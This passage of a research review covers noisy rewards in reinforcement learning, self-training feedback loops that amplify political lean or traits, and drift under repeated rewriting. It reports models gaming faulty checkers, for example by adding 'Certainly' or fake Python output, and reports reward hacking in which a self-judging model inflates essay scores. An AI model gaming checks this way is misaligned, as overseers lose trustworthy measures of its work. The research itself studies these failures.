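In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and deliberately reversed all the test results used in training for randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score with correct results, and at 30% it was about two points lower. The loss at 20% could be larger, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. By the formula for random flips, only a fifth of the average update remains at that rate, and noise can easily hide it.

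Errors that follow a pattern have more varied effects. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums of decimal numbers with deliberately faulty checkers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker accepted every response containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy leveled off too early. Accuracy fell almost to zero with a checker that accepted every response containing "python", and the model wrote Python-like code followed by an invented result.

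A checker with a lower initial error rate could even produce less accurate models. When the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side, accuracy levelled off. When Egashira and colleagues halved this range so that the checker accepted errors on one side only, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up less accurate. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

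These experiments also show that measuring updates at a single moment can understate a fault that few answers trigger at first, because the fault can spread as the model learns to trigger it. With the two-sided range, the checker was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Checkers that wrongly rejected answers had the opposite effect, because the model could learn to avoid the fault. When one rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

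Using a perfect checker at every tenth step mostly removed the plateau, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports worse results for noisy labels. When models were trained on noisy data, accuracy on competition problems showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, both with GRPO and with five more advanced algorithms. With clean data, it kept improving. The difference may arise because a wrong label in a dataset stays wrong each time the model trains on that problem, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time. If so, errors that cancel within one batch might still add up over many batches.

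Errors can also cancel among the answers to a single prompt. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) points out that in speech recognition, if the label contains a wrong word that none of the model's transcripts reproduces, every transcript loses the same reward, and GRPO removes this shared penalty when it subtracts the group average. This works best when the label comes from another model that makes different mistakes. It can't help with a wrong majority vote, because the winning answer is always one the model produced.

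### From one update to many

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps with gold labels and, separately, with majority votes, using the same prompts in the same order. Training on majority votes continued to follow the gold direction. On a fixed set of prompts, misdirection fell from 0.48 before training to 0.24 at step 20.

Small errors can still accumulate. To a first approximation, the gap between the two runs is proportional to the sum of the errors from all steps so far. It grows with the square root of the number of steps if those errors are unrelated, and in proportion to that number if they are aligned. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors of two different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.400 for gold updates and 0.001 for a random reward. The total error after T steps grew roughly as T^0.594, slightly faster than a random walk. When the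 researchers gave each step's error a random sign, the exponent was 0.540 (95% interval 0.522 to 0.576).

Nine steps are weak evidence about a run of several hundred, but they allow a rough extrapolation. If every error had the same length and the average cosine stayed at 0.03, the total error after 500 steps would be 89 times as long as one error, compared with 22 times for a random walk. On the same assumptions, gold updates with a cosine of 0.4 would add up to 317 times the length of one update. Errors would then reduce progress without reversing it. By this estimate, a collapse requires the errors to become more alike during training, or the gold updates to become weaker or less consistent.

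The two runs did end up with different abilities. On MATH-500, the most frequent answer among 64 samples was correct 74.7% of the time before training. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% with voting and 84.5% with gold labels. Accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with gold labels. Voting therefore achieved about 90% of the gold-label run's improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of its improvement in majority answers, as one would expect if voting mainly sharpened the model.

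Training on other problems nevertheless corrected some errors. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After 20 steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of these (20%), compared with 7% from resampling alone. Only three of the 68 majority answers that were initially correct became wrong.

The researchers could not fully explain why gold labels did better. Doubling the batch size did not clearly close the gap at step 10, so misdirection within each batch is unlikely to be the main cause. They trained only one model, for a short time and with two runs per reward. They did not analyse the sharp rise in the voting run's entropy after step 15. Shafayat and colleagues saw almost random text in their collapsed models, so the rise could be an early sign of collapse, but the run ended too soon to tell.

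Measuring each update separately also misses how the model affects its own later labels. At step 20, labels from the original model were almost as accurate as current votes: the majority answer was correct on 33% of prompts, compared with 35% for current votes. But they produced only 63% of the gold update, while current votes produced 98%. Current votes are therefore better for a single update, but in the longer runs by Shafayat and colleagues, stored labels made training more stable, probably because they could not deteriorate with the model.

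### Which collapses does this explain?

Coherent errors best explain the runs in which a model gives one answer to every prompt, because updates that favour the same answer on every prompt add up. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. On two problems, one asking for a quantity of sugar and the other for the maximum speed of a wheel, the model worked out the correct result in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer.

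Errors that share a direction can also be confined to a narrow range of tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that majority-vote training on mathematics could collapse without much effect on programming and general-knowledge tests that used different answer formats. This fits the success of OM-GRPO, which excludes the final answer's tokens from training.

How the errors become coherent remains unexplained. Wilson and colleagues found almost no shared direction among prompts up to step 20, but most of the collapses came after hundreds of steps. Ding's account of collapse in large training sets is one possible explanation. In that theory, however, sharpening that carries over from one problem to others can protect the model, so extra data may stop being harmful. A direct test would measure how closely the errors align throughout a run that ends in collapse.

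Wilson and colleagues also expect training to go wrong when a model revisits the same prompts until its errors accumulate. Experiments by He and colleagues give this prediction mixed support. Their run on 32 problems repeated the same wrong labels at every step, but the damage was limited to those problems. In another run, with 40 competition problems in every batch, accuracy rose on those problems and on a separate test. Repetition may do limited damage because a prompt stops producing updates once all the model's answers to it agree.

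Cancellation also requires a gold signal strong enough to outweigh the errors. The small model that Wang and colleagues trained on AIME 2025 solved almost none of the problems at the start, so the gold update would have been close to zero, and even unrelated errors could outweigh it. The same model may have collapsed on multiple-choice questions for a different reason. A wrong vote for option C on one question can make C more likely on all the others, while wrong answers to open mathematics problems can take many forms. If this inference is right, errors should add up more easily in tasks with only a few possible answers, such as multiple-choice tests and ratings, than in the open mathematics problems that Wilson and colleagues studied.

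## Whether training on feedback pushes opinions to extremes

Feedback on opinions can push a model steadily in one direction even if none of the feedback is mistaken. The question of whether to raise a tax has no gold label, so a user who prefers one answer has not mislabelled anything. But if the people or models giving feedback slightly favour one side, they may do so on many prompts and in every round, and the updates then add up as coherent errors do.

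Discussions of polarisation often conflate three different results. A model can become more one-sided, for example by supporting a tax increase in 90% of its answers instead of 50%. Its statements can become more extreme, moving from "raise the tax a little" to "double it". Two models' opinions can also move further apart. Each can happen without the others. A model that goes from 50% to 90% support may still choose between the same two mild sentences, one for and one against, and two models can both become one-sided in the same direction without moving apart.

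### How a slight lean grows

A model asked about the tax gives answer A, in favour, with probability p, and otherwise gives answer B, against. In each round it writes pairs of answers, a selector keeps one answer from each pair, and the next model learns to reproduce the kept answers in the same proportions. If both answers in a pair are the same, the choice makes no difference. If they differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), the selector keeps A with probability s. The new probability of A is therefore

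p_new = p² + 2p(1 − p)s = p + (2s − 1)p(1 − p)

The table follows two identical models whose selectors have opposite but weak preferences.

| Round | p when s = 0.55 | p when s = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.623 | 0.377 |
| 10 | 0.733 | 0.267 |
| 15 | 0.821 | 0.179 |
| 22 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 45 | 0.991 | 0.009 |

Each round multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 1.1. After three rounds p has risen only from 0.50 to 0.57. By round 22 the models are 81 percentage points apart, although their selectors differ by only ten points in how often they prefer A.

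In this calculation the model starts with no lean and acquires one from the selector. In self-rewarding the model is its own selector, so s can depend on p. If it prefers A as often as it writes A, then s equals p and the update becomes 3p² − 2p³, which is also the chance that at least two of three samples are A. A model that starts at 0.55 then reaches 0.92 in six rounds, and one that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.08. The starting point therefore determines where a self-judging model ends up, whereas with a fixed outside selector the feedback does.

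### Selection by users

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. They had image generators in mind, since these often show a user four pictures and the user picks one, which may later enter a training set. In their theory the model produces K outputs, and the chance that the user keeps output x is proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward. The next model then has

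p_new(x) = p(x) × average of [ K·e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the other K − 1 outputs) ]

For two outputs whose rewards differ by 0.2, s is 0.55 and the formula reduces to the one above. p rises faster when the user chooses among more outputs. With the same difference in reward, it reaches 0.9 in about 15 rounds when the user chooses among four outputs, and in 11 when the number of outputs, K, is very large. In that limit, t rounds of selection produce the same model as ordinary reward training with a drift penalty of weight 1/t, so each further round has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

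Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to producing only the highest-reward outputs that the starting model could produce, in their original proportions. For example, if users like two statements equally and prefer them to everything else, and the first was twice as common at the start, it remains twice as common at the end. The proof assumes that each new model fits the selected data perfectly and that the starting model gives the best outputs some probability. They also show that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average therefore rises fastest when outputs differ most in reward, and it stops rising when they no longer differ.

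The theorem predicts that outputs will become more one-sided whenever rewards differ, but more extreme only if users reward extreme statements. If users preferred "raise the tax a little" to both "double it" and "abolish it", the same loop would remove the two extreme statements.

The experiments by Ferbach and colleagues used small images and artificial data, not text. In one, the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an aeroplane. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, of which 2,500 were selected using this reward, and the outputs converged on aeroplanes. In another experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever of ten categories it chose. This reward did not single out any category, but some still grew at the expense of others, presumably because the classifier was more confident about them. Selection can therefore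 skew a model's outputs in a direction that the reward was not designed to favour.

### What real data changes

Adding fresh real data to the training set can stop the lean from growing before the model becomes completely one-sided. Suppose every round adds real answers to the tax question, and these are evenly divided. Their pull toward 0.5 then balances the selector's push at the following values of p.

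| Selected model outputs as a share of the training data | p settles at (s = 0.55) | p settles at (s = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Half real data nearly cancels this weak preference. With 10% real data, the two models still end 38 points apart.

Ferbach and colleagues proved a general limit on how far a model can move from the real data when that data is included in training. When the ratio of selected outputs to real data, λ, is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence between the model and the real data never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). The average of e^r still ends up higher than in the real data. The limit can be very loose, however. With two samples (K = 2) and λ at one half, it is 0.69, which equals the divergence between an evenly divided population and a model that always answers A. The theorem therefore doesn't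 rule out such a model, although the direct calculation gives a p of only about 0.51. In an image experiment with the same λ, the ten categories kept roughly equal shares, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

Real data gives less protection against people who deliberately select misleading outputs. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) mixed real images with outputs that an attacker had chosen. The real images moved the model's outputs back toward the real distribution, but a limited number was not enough to offset the attack.

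### Data feedback loops without a selector

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studied a loop in which nobody chooses among the model's outputs. A company trains a model on internet data, some users post the model's outputs online, and the company trains the next version on the enlarged dataset. A bias can still grow in this loop if the model exaggerates patterns in its training data.

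Their example is a set of pictures in which nobody can tell whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds of the labels are "nurse". If a model always gives the most probable label, it labels everyone a nurse, which makes the next dataset more lopsided. If it samples its labels instead, the proportion stays the same on average, as with the jacket model trained on its unfiltered answers.

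The condition for stability follows from this difference. Let δ be the largest gap between the bias in a model's outputs and the bias in the data it trained on. If people contribute m new examples per round and the model contributes k, then

total growth in bias ≤ δ × (m + k)/m

for any number of rounds, provided that δ does not increase as the dataset grows. When the model labels 80% of the new examples, the factor is 5, so a gap of one percentage point can grow to at most five.

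Taori and Hashimoto tested this on text with the smallest version of GPT-2. The initial dataset contained 20,000 sentences, many of them toxic, each split into a prompt and a human-written continuation. Each round added 5,000 examples, and the model wrote the continuations for 4,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again on the whole dataset. They compared two methods of decoding (choosing the words), nucleus (top-p) sampling and beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation.

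The original data were 23% toxic, but a separate classifier flagged only 14.5% of the first model's continuations as toxic. After 13 rounds, that share was unchanged with nucleus sampling and had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. The same process can therefore make an unwanted trait rarer if the model underrepresents it to begin with. Repetitive punctuation, however, became more common. The average number of quotation marks per text rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, more than the formula allowed, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling.

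A larger shift occurred in a model that labelled photographs of activities. In activities where about 70% of the people in the dataset were women, the first model labelled 90% of people as female. After 16 rounds in which models wrote 80% of the labels, it labelled 97% as female. In activities with mostly male labels, the share it labelled as male rose. A model can become more one-sided in opposite directions on different prompts, and an average over all prompts could hide both changes. The formula gave no useful limit here, because five times the 20-point gap is 100 points.

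### Political lean over successive rounds

Later researchers have studied opinions in similar loops by tracking the political lean of the text. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained repeatedly on its own political texts. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, found that political bias also grew in newer models. A loop is performative when a model's behaviour affects who uses it, and so changes the data used to train its next version.

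The researchers' main political test used American news. The model read 256 tokens of an article and wrote the next 256, and a classifier labelled each continuation as left-leaning or right-leaning. The test articles were evenly divided between the two, so an unbiased model should produce about 50% of each. Training began with 5,000 articles, 40% of them left-leaning, which was the group designated as disadvantaged. No real users took part, so the researchers lowered that share to 22% over three rounds to imitate left-leaning users abandoning a model that served them badly.

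The table gives the percentage of right-leaning continuations for Llama-3.1-8B. The rows with human text use the same changing mixture of articles but replace the model's continuations with the originals.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the previous model, model-written text | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Continue from the previous model, human text | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
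| Restart from the base model, model-written text | 55.9 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Restart from the base model, human text | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 60.9 |

When each version continued from the last, the model's own text produced a shift about 12 percentage points larger than human text did. Restarting reduced that difference to about 4 points. The classifier recorded only which side a text was on, so it could detect texts becoming more one-sided but not more extreme. The texts also became less coherent, with average quality falling from 2.54 to 2.25 out of 3. The researchers had checked the classifier on human-written articles, and it may be less accurate on garbled ones.

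Llama-2-7B shifted right even without the imposed loss of left-leaning articles. The right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when left-leaning articles became rarer, and to 74.6% when their share stayed at 40% and only the prompts changed. With the same prompts in every round, it reached 70.6%. These runs support the claim that self-training can amplify a political lean, but give little evidence that the simulated departure of users amplified it further.

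Wang, Cai and colleagues also tested two other biases. The model's preference for factual over creative answers grew, and it grew faster when the researchers made creative prompts rarer. In mathematics, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems shrank, but the model also became less accurate overall, so the smaller gap hardly made it fairer.

The political lean did not grow when the researchers trained with DPO on pairs ranked only by fluency. In the loop that continued from the previous model, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3%. The researchers suggest that learning to tell good text from bad also makes biased patterns less preferred. A simpler explanation follows from the selection calculation. If fluency is unrelated to political lean, s is close to 0.5, and selection does not push p in either direction.

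Their remedy changes both the selection and the mixture. The model writes several continuations of each article, normally four, and a formula scores them:

reward = 1 × fluency + 3 × similarity

Similarity is +1 if the continuation is close enough in content to the human-written one and −1 otherwise. It substitutes for a direct check that the political lean has been preserved. The procedure also takes more continuations from the shrinking group. It was the best of five strategies on the news task. On the creative-writing task, it came second to keeping all the earlier data, including the original human answers. On news, keeping the earlier data only slowed the growth of the lean. The procedure needs human-written continuations of the same articles, which a loop working on new questions would lack.

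*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that generated tweets became less extreme, though still political, as models were fine-tuned over successive generations. The researchers divided tweets by senators into left-wing and right-wing sets, and the lean of the human data affected both the size and the direction of the shift. One possible reason is the early stage of model collapse, when models lose rare kinds of text, such as extreme tweets. This result need not contradict the news experiment, because a model could take one side more often while expressing it more mildly.

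### Traits that fade and traits that grow

Roe and colleagues examined seven traits, including pessimism about human nature, a negative view of Nvidia stock, superstitious optimism and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user). They trained a model to show a trait, then had each version produce the training data for the next. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in round 4 or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

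When each new model started from the original one and imitated its predecessor's text, traits mostly persisted or faded. In tests with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials met the threshold for amplification. In the question-and-answer setting, amplification often failed to recur when runs were repeated. The researchers repeated one amplified run for superstitious optimism ten times from the same first model with different random seeds, and the increase never recurred. For sycophancy, it recurred in five of ten repeats. When they also retrained the first model, amplification did not recur in any of the cases they repeated.

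DPO produced different results when each round continued training the previous round's model. The preferred answer in every pair came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, as if users always liked newer versions better. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, emotional style grew over the rounds in most settings, and some runs ended at an extreme. When every round restarted from the original model, these traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second round.

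The choice of pairs helps explain the growth. Suppose the latest model shows a trait in 70% of its answers and the original in 30%. When only one answer in a pair shows the trait, it is the preferred answer 84% of the time. If training raises the latest model's share to 90%, that figure becomes 95%. The signal in favour of the trait grows stronger as the model changes, whereas imitation only trains the next model to match the last one. The drift penalty doesn't prevent this growth, because the researchers reset its reference to the current model in each round.

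This growth did not always reduce diversity. In DPO runs that stayed coherent, the model's possible continuations at first became more varied as the trait grew stronger. The amplified models still deteriorated, with much shorter sentences and, in one run that used imitation, answers that turned into repeated emojis.

The experiments may overstate the effect of real feedback, because users may stop preferring newer versions once a trait becomes irritating. In the selection calculation, s would then fall to 0.5 or below before the model reached an extreme. The experiments also used small datasets and only 12 questions per trait, and none of the traits was a position on the political left–right scale.

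### Two models with different audiences

The third result, two models moving apart, requires different feedback for each model. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether politically different audiences could provide it. The study used OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice survey questions with answers from American Democrats and Republicans.

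In each run, the researchers made two copies of a model. One learned from a group of simulated users that was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from a group with the opposite mix. The original model wrote eight candidate answers to each of 500 questions, and 50 simulated users per question each gave a preference. Every Democrat preferred a candidate with the answer most popular among Democrats and rejected one with the least popular, and Republicans did the same with their party's answers. The researchers then used DPO to train each copy on the resulting pairs, and tested both copies on 160 new questions chosen because the parties disagreed strongly about them.

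| Model | New questions on which the two copies chose different answers (average of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |

In all five runs for each model, the copy trained mainly by Democrats chose answers that were on average more popular among Democrats than the other copy's answers. If the direction were random, all five runs of a model would match the prediction about 3% of the time. For Qwen, the difference appeared on a subject such as foreign policy or the economy even when the researchers removed every question on that subject from training. This transfer was weaker and less consistent in the other two models.

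The feedback was deliberately strong. On a question where the parties favour opposite answers, it corresponds to an s of 0.9, which would raise p from 0.5 to 0.96 in three rounds of the selection calculation. With gentler training, the Qwen copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on only 3.8%. The main experiment also didn't include pairs of copies trained on the same kind of feedback, so chance differences in training may have caused some of the disagreements. The consistent political direction is therefore better evidence than the size of the percentages.

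A further experiment with a smaller Qwen model suggests that the separation depended largely on the audience. As Törnberg and colleagues replaced feedback from each copy's own audience with feedback from the whole survey population, disagreement fell from 31.9% with none replaced to 16.9% with half replaced and 3.8% with all replaced. The 3.8% is a rough estimate of the disagreement that chance alone produces in this setting. Disagreement rose with more feedback from the same audience, from 20.6% with ten users per question to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. However, each setting had only one run, and the setting that both experiments included, 20 users with separate audiences, gave 26.9% in one and 31.9% in the other.

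Two models can disagree on a question without either having become extreme. In the run with 31.9% disagreement, the average gap in the answers' partisan lead (Democratic support minus Republican support) was only 5.7 percentage points. Many of the differing answers must have had similar partisan appeal, or differed in the opposite direction from the one expected.

A single model can also learn to answer Democrats and Republicans differently. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party, Mistral gave the two groups different answers on 19% to 24% of new questions, and Qwen did so on 3% to 4%. Comparing models without mentioning the user's party would miss this form of political division.

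### Do the differences feed on themselves?

All the fine-tuning in this study happened in one stage. To examine repeated rounds, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models over 100 steps. Positions ran from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. The users formed two groups centred at −0.4 and +0.4, and the models started close to zero. Users tended to choose the model nearest to their own views, and each model then changed its position z according to

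z_new = z + η(f − z) − λz

where f is the average feedback from its users, η sets how fast it adapts, and λ pulls it back toward zero. Small initial differences grew as models attracted different audiences and learned from them. Almost all of this growth disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback among models, so it depended on each model learning from its own users.

Whether the differences grow depends on α, which measures how strongly users respond to political distance. With the paper's standard settings of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, a rough calculation suggests that differences between models that are still close together grow only if α exceeds about 2.9. Without any pull toward zero, this threshold would be about 2.4. Törnberg and colleagues estimated α from an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among AI systems. The estimates were 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0, depending on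 the task and on how far apart people perceived the systems to be. Only the highest exceeds the threshold, and the main simulation used 4. Loyalty could make growth more likely, since 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

The simulation also limits how far the models can move, because its equation makes each model approach the average view of its audience. If the audiences split perfectly into the two groups, the models settle at about −0.33 and +0.33, slightly more moderate than their users' averages. The selection calculation has no such limit, so a 55% preference eventually produces a model that gives the same answer every time. Which description fits better depends on how developers use feedback in training. The continual DPO runs by Roe and colleagues that ended at an extreme look more like selection. Pooling feedback or restarting from the original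 model weakens the push in either case.

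## Whether repeated rewriting pushes text to extremes without training

A text can change steadily as a model rewrites it many times, even if the model's parameters stay fixed. This can happen because the model favours certain wordings or positions, because an instruction or a judge pushes the text one way, or because the model samples its words at random. A frozen model is therefore a useful comparison for training loops. If its rewrites make an essay more one-sided, training may cause less of a similar change in a training loop than it seems to.

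### Rewriting for a judge and for an audience

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both author and judge of personal essays for college applications, starting from 23 human-written essays. At each step the judge scored the current version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author wrote a new version. After five rewrites, people with a humanities background graded all the versions using the same written criteria. Three people graded each essay, and nobody saw more than one version from the same chain of rewrites.

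With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell at the last rewrite. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The human scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Those for depth, detail and style levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few. GPT-4 also inflated its essays' scores, but the human scores rose in the later rewrites.

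When a copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so a fixed bias in the judge can't fully explain the gap. The gap appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier versions, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although 23 essays per setting could be too few to detect a real one. Pan and colleagues suggest that the shared history leads the author and judge to misread the criteria in the same way. This judge drifted because its prompt changed, whereas any drift in a self-rewarding judge comes from changes in its parameters.

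Pan and colleagues also describe concurrent work by another team, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement and the tweets became more toxic. The feedback came from simulated users, so the result is weak evidence about real audiences.

The effect of a slight preference for harsher versions can build up over repeated rewrites, as it can in training, but only within one post. The next post starts fresh, whereas a trained model would carry the harsher style into everything it writes.

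### Iterated learning

A text can drift without a judge if each rewriter fills in what it expects to find. Cognitive scientists study this with iterated learning, a chain in which each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) applies this theory to language models by treating each model as a Bayesian learner, which combines the examples with its prior, the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence.

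Suppose a rewriter receives three sentences about the tax and has to decide whether a supporter or an opponent wrote them. A supporter makes each sentence favourable with probability 0.7, and an opponent with probability 0.3. The rewriter's prior is 0.75 for a supporter, which is odds of 3 to 1. If one sentence is favourable and two are unfavourable, the odds become

3 × (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 1.29

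The rewriter therefore gives "supporter" a probability of 0.56, even though most of the text is against the tax. It then chooses one of the two hypotheses and writes three new sentences to fit it, and the next rewriter starts from those sentences.

The outcome depends on whether the rewriter samples a hypothesis in proportion to its probability or always takes the more probable one. The table gives the chance that the current rewriter writes as a supporter.

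| Rewrite | Sampling, first writer an opponent | Sampling, first writer a supporter | Most probable, first writer an opponent | Most probable, first writer a supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

By the fifth rewrite, the original writer's opinion has little effect. Chains that sample a hypothesis settle at the prior of 0.75, while chains that take the more probable hypothesis amplify it to 0.96. Ren and colleagues prove a stronger result for the second kind of chain, in which the learners end up certain of the hypothesis with the highest prior. The learners in this example don't become fully certain, because all three of a supporter's sentences are occasionally unfavourable by chance.

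It is unclear which version fits language models better. Ren and colleagues argue that a model reading examples from a copy of itself in effect picks the most probable hypothesis. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, assume that it samples a hypothesis instead. Both accounts assume that a model uses the examples in its prompt roughly as a Bayesian learner would.

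Neither version predicts that text will become extreme in general, since a prior can favour moderate positions. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps with GPT-4 on each of several tasks. In one task, GPT-4 estimated men's lifespans, and the chains settled after about two steps on a distribution that resembled human expectations. In another task, GPT-4 saw ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of landing heads, and the researchers used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. The chains started at 30%, 50% or 70% heads, but most ended near 0% or 100%.

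Zhu and Griffiths interpret this split as GPT-4's prior for proportions, which resembles the human one. But chance alone could produce much of it. If GPT-4 had repeated the share of heads it saw, random drift would have worked as it does in the prime-number example, with a sample of ten. After 12 steps, the average chance that two flips differ would have fallen to 28% of its starting value.

### What a check removes from the chain

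The theory by Ren and colleagues also covers chains with a filter. If the filter rules out some hypotheses, the chain moves toward the remaining one with the highest prior. They tested this with a puzzle in which certain objects switch on a light. A model inferred a rule from examples and wrote new examples that fitted the rule, and the next copy of the model saw only those. To plant a preference, they named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over the chain, the models became more inclined to infer that the screen was off. When the examples gave only weak evidence, the probability the models gave to this approached 1 under five of the six prompts tested.

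The chains also lost information. In a version that started with eight examples, the final rules of four models correctly predicted only 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight on average. When an outside program checked each rule against the original examples, these averages rose to between 6.5 and 7.7. For the three models that could also check their own rules, self-checking helped less than the program did.

But the outside check did not remove the planted preference. The share of chains that ended with the screen off was 20% to 90% without the check and 30% to 100% with it, depending on the model. A rule could satisfy all eight examples with or without the preference, so the program could not filter the preference out. Similarly, a verifier in a training loop can keep a model's mathematics accurate without preventing its style or political lean from drifting.

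### How far one pass can move a stance

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether text becomes more extreme when it passes through a model. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and had it write a short argument for one of five positions, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". A separate call to the same model then read the argument and chose the position it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each position on each of 112 propositions.

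Polarisation here means a change from "Agree" to "Agree strongly" or from "Disagree" to "Disagree strongly". Moderation is the reverse, and flipping is a move to the opposite side. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all trials. In the remaining trials, a neutral position became an opinion or an opinion became neutral.

| Model | Position preserved | Polarisation | Moderation | Flipping |
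|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.8 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0 | 24.6 | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6 | 24.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.3 | 32.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 51.9 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4 | 17.4 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3 | 19.1 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 67.3 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 54.5 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

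Polarisation exceeded moderation in every model. The highest possible polarisation rate is 40%, because only two of the five starting positions can polarise. GPT-5.4's rate was 32.8%, so about 82% of its moderate positions became strong ones.

Part of this change happens when the model reads the argument. For the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", nine people read 100 arguments by GPT-5.4. Most readers took the arguments written for "Disagree" as simple disagreement, but GPT-5.4 consistently read them as strong disagreement. When GPT-5.4 had to argue for "Agree", however, most readers took each of the 20 arguments as disagreement. The error can therefore arise in either reading or writing, although one proposition is little evidence of how often each is responsible. Asking GPT-5.4 to review its work as an impartial third party and to reason at medium effort cut polarisation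 across all the propositions to 11.9%.

Liu and colleagues tested a single pass of writing and reading and left longer chains to future work. Their figures allow only a rough guess about how longer chains would behave. GPT-5.4 preserved "Agree strongly" in 99.6% of trials and "Disagree strongly" in 98.2%, so a position that becomes extreme would tend to stay extreme.

The effect of repeated rewriting on neutral positions is harder to extrapolate. GPT-5.4 preserved them 70% of the time, which would leave about 3% after ten passes if every proposition behaved like the average. But on 53% of the propositions, its preservation of neutral positions was statistically indistinguishable from perfect, so neutrality might last through many passes on some subjects and disappear almost immediately on others. For "Agree" and "Disagree", preservation was statistically indistinguishable from perfect on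 only 2% to 3% of propositions.

### Chains that settle and chains that wander

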